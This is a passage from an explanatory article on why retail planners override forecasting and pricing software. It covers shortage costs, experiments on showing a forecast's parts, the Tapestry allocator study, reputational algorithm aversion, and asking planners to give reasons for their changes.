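| Profit if customers want 80 | £3,000 | £2,800 |
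| Profit if customers want 100 | £4,000 | £3,800 |
| Profit if customers want 120 | £4,000 | £4,800 |
| Average profit | £3,667 | £3,800 |

The override makes the forecast less accurate but increases the shop's profit. Its forecast value added is −6.7 units, so a manager who judged planners by that measure would discourage a good decision. Some of the upward overrides that look like optimism in the large datasets may be attempts to avoid running out of stock.

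Raising the forecast is still a poor way to prevent shortages if the ordering software already holds extra stock of products that are expensive to run out of. The planner then allows for the same cost twice, much as the grocery planners did with discounts. It would be better to keep the forecast as the best guess and account for shortage costs in the ordering rule, since others in the company may use the same forecast to book lorries or hire staff.

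Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments on software that set prices and found that human interventions can reduce profit, especially interventions that looked likely to do badly beforehand. Although the experiments concerned prices, a company could apply the same idea to forecasts and check risky overrides, such as doubling the forecast for a product with steady sales, before releasing them.

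### Whether explaining the forecast helps

If planners double-count promotions because they can't see what the software has included, showing them should help. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) tested this with about 230 online participants who worked, or hoped to work, in management or sales. Each reviewed 14-day forecasts for three food products, based on real Walmart sales.

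The model calculated each forecast by starting with a general level of sales and adding effects for the time of year, the day of the week and special events. For Memorial Day 2016, it started with 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, which gives about 70. One version of the software showed only the forecast, another also showed these parts, and a third let people change the parts.

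| Version | Forecasts changed | Size of changes (1 = total change needed for perfect forecasts) | Final error (1 = the machine's error) | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 0.38 | 1.07 | 5.13 |
| Parts shown | 78% | 0.25 | 1.05 | 4.74 |
| Parts shown and adjustable | 62% | 0.32 | 1.08 | 4.31 |

Seeing a forecast's parts led people to change the forecast less, but it did not make their final forecasts significantly more accurate. With all three versions, people made the forecasts slightly worse on average. Letting them change the parts was risky because redrawing one weekly pattern alters many days at once. Four of the five largest changes came from the version that allowed this.

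People were least satisfied with the version that gave them the most control, and its users reported understanding the model less than users of the other versions. Perhaps seeing the model's complexity made them realize how much they didn't understand. This complicates the earlier finding that people like models they can modify, where they only had to change a number.

Explanations had little chance to improve accuracy in this experiment. Participants had no information that the model lacked, so they couldn't use the parts to check whether the model had already included something they knew. They also earned a bonus for improving a forecast and lost nothing for making it worse, which encouraged them to gamble. Feddersen adds that participants could choose which version to sign up for. The shortest version, which had no explanations, paid the most per hour and may have attracted people who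 were more interested in the bonus.

Making an algorithm easy to understand seemed to backfire at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two algorithms that advised staff called allocators on how many products to send to each store. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, one was a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, which allocators could easily follow. The other was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales plus promotions and holidays, and allocators couldn't see how it reached its answers.

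Allocators accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often and got better results with it. In 31 interviews with 14 employees, DeStefano and colleagues found what they call overconfident troubleshooting. When the simple algorithm recommended something surprising, allocators invented an explanation of where it had gone wrong and overruled it. Stores then ran out of stock more often and sold less. Allocators could not do this with the opaque model because they could not see how it worked. They were also more willing to accept its advice because they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it.

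This comparison can't show that hiding a model's reasoning increases trust, because the two algorithms used different data and the involvement of allocators' colleagues favoured the opaque one. An allocator could also have good reason to doubt a three-week average just before a holiday, since the average doesn't account for the upcoming holiday. However, DeStefano and colleagues report that the algorithms performed similarly, so allocators should not have treated the simple one as much worse.

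The participants in Feddersen's experiment had no expertise they could use to question the model, while the allocators knew their stores and could always think of a reason why a simple rule might be wrong. An explanation probably helps more if it answers the question a planner is about to act on. For the lemonade promotion, the note "includes 40 extra cases for the promotion" would be more useful than a full account of the model. Neither study tested a note like this with planners who had useful information of their own.

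### Trusting a forecast and changing it anyway

Planners override forecasts for several reasons, and only some of them involve doubting the software. The table lists the likely signs of each reason in a company's records.

| Reason | Likely pattern of overrides | Effect of a more accurate machine |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the software | Larger changes after it misses | Fewer overrides once planners notice |
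| Private knowledge | Changes around events missing from its data | Little, unless it receives the information |
| Unequal costs | Regular increases where shortages are expensive | Smaller increases, as there is less uncertainty to cover |
| Wanting a say | Many small changes in both directions | Little |
| Wanting to look skilled | Changes that other people will see | Little |

Planners' desire to have a say could explain many of the small changes that did harm in the four-company study. A planner whose job is to review forecasts may feel that leaving them alone looks like doing nothing. Feddersen's review of earlier research notes that an adjustment can show colleagues that someone has checked the forecast and make the planner appear competent, especially if nobody measures accuracy afterwards. It also describes analysts at a pharmaceutical company who changed forecasts because colleagues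 wanted a model that followed past sales more closely.

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents an economic model of this concern for appearances. Workers forecast an outcome using their own information and an algorithm's, and whether they follow the algorithm affects how able they seem. If the best forecasters sometimes know better than the algorithm, someone who always follows it appears to have nothing to add. Less able workers therefore have a reason to override it even when they believe it is right. The model shows that apparent algorithm aversion can arise without distrust, but it does not establish how often this happens.

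IESE Business School reports that most managers at the fashion retailer Zara were more likely to depart from a pricing tool's recommendations when they had too many to check, although other busy planners may leave most forecasts alone. Clearer feedback about the revenue they achieved led the Zara managers who overrode the tool most often to follow it more, which suggests some of them had wrongly thought they were improving on it.

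A company can learn which overrides help by asking planners to choose a reason whenever they change a forecast, then calculating the value added for each reason. If changes labelled "local event" help and those labelled "looks too low" don't, planners can keep making the first kind. Asking for reasons may also improve the overrides. Feddersen cites an experiment by Goodwin in which people had to request a change explicitly or give a reason for it. They made fewer harmful changes but still made the beneficial ones.
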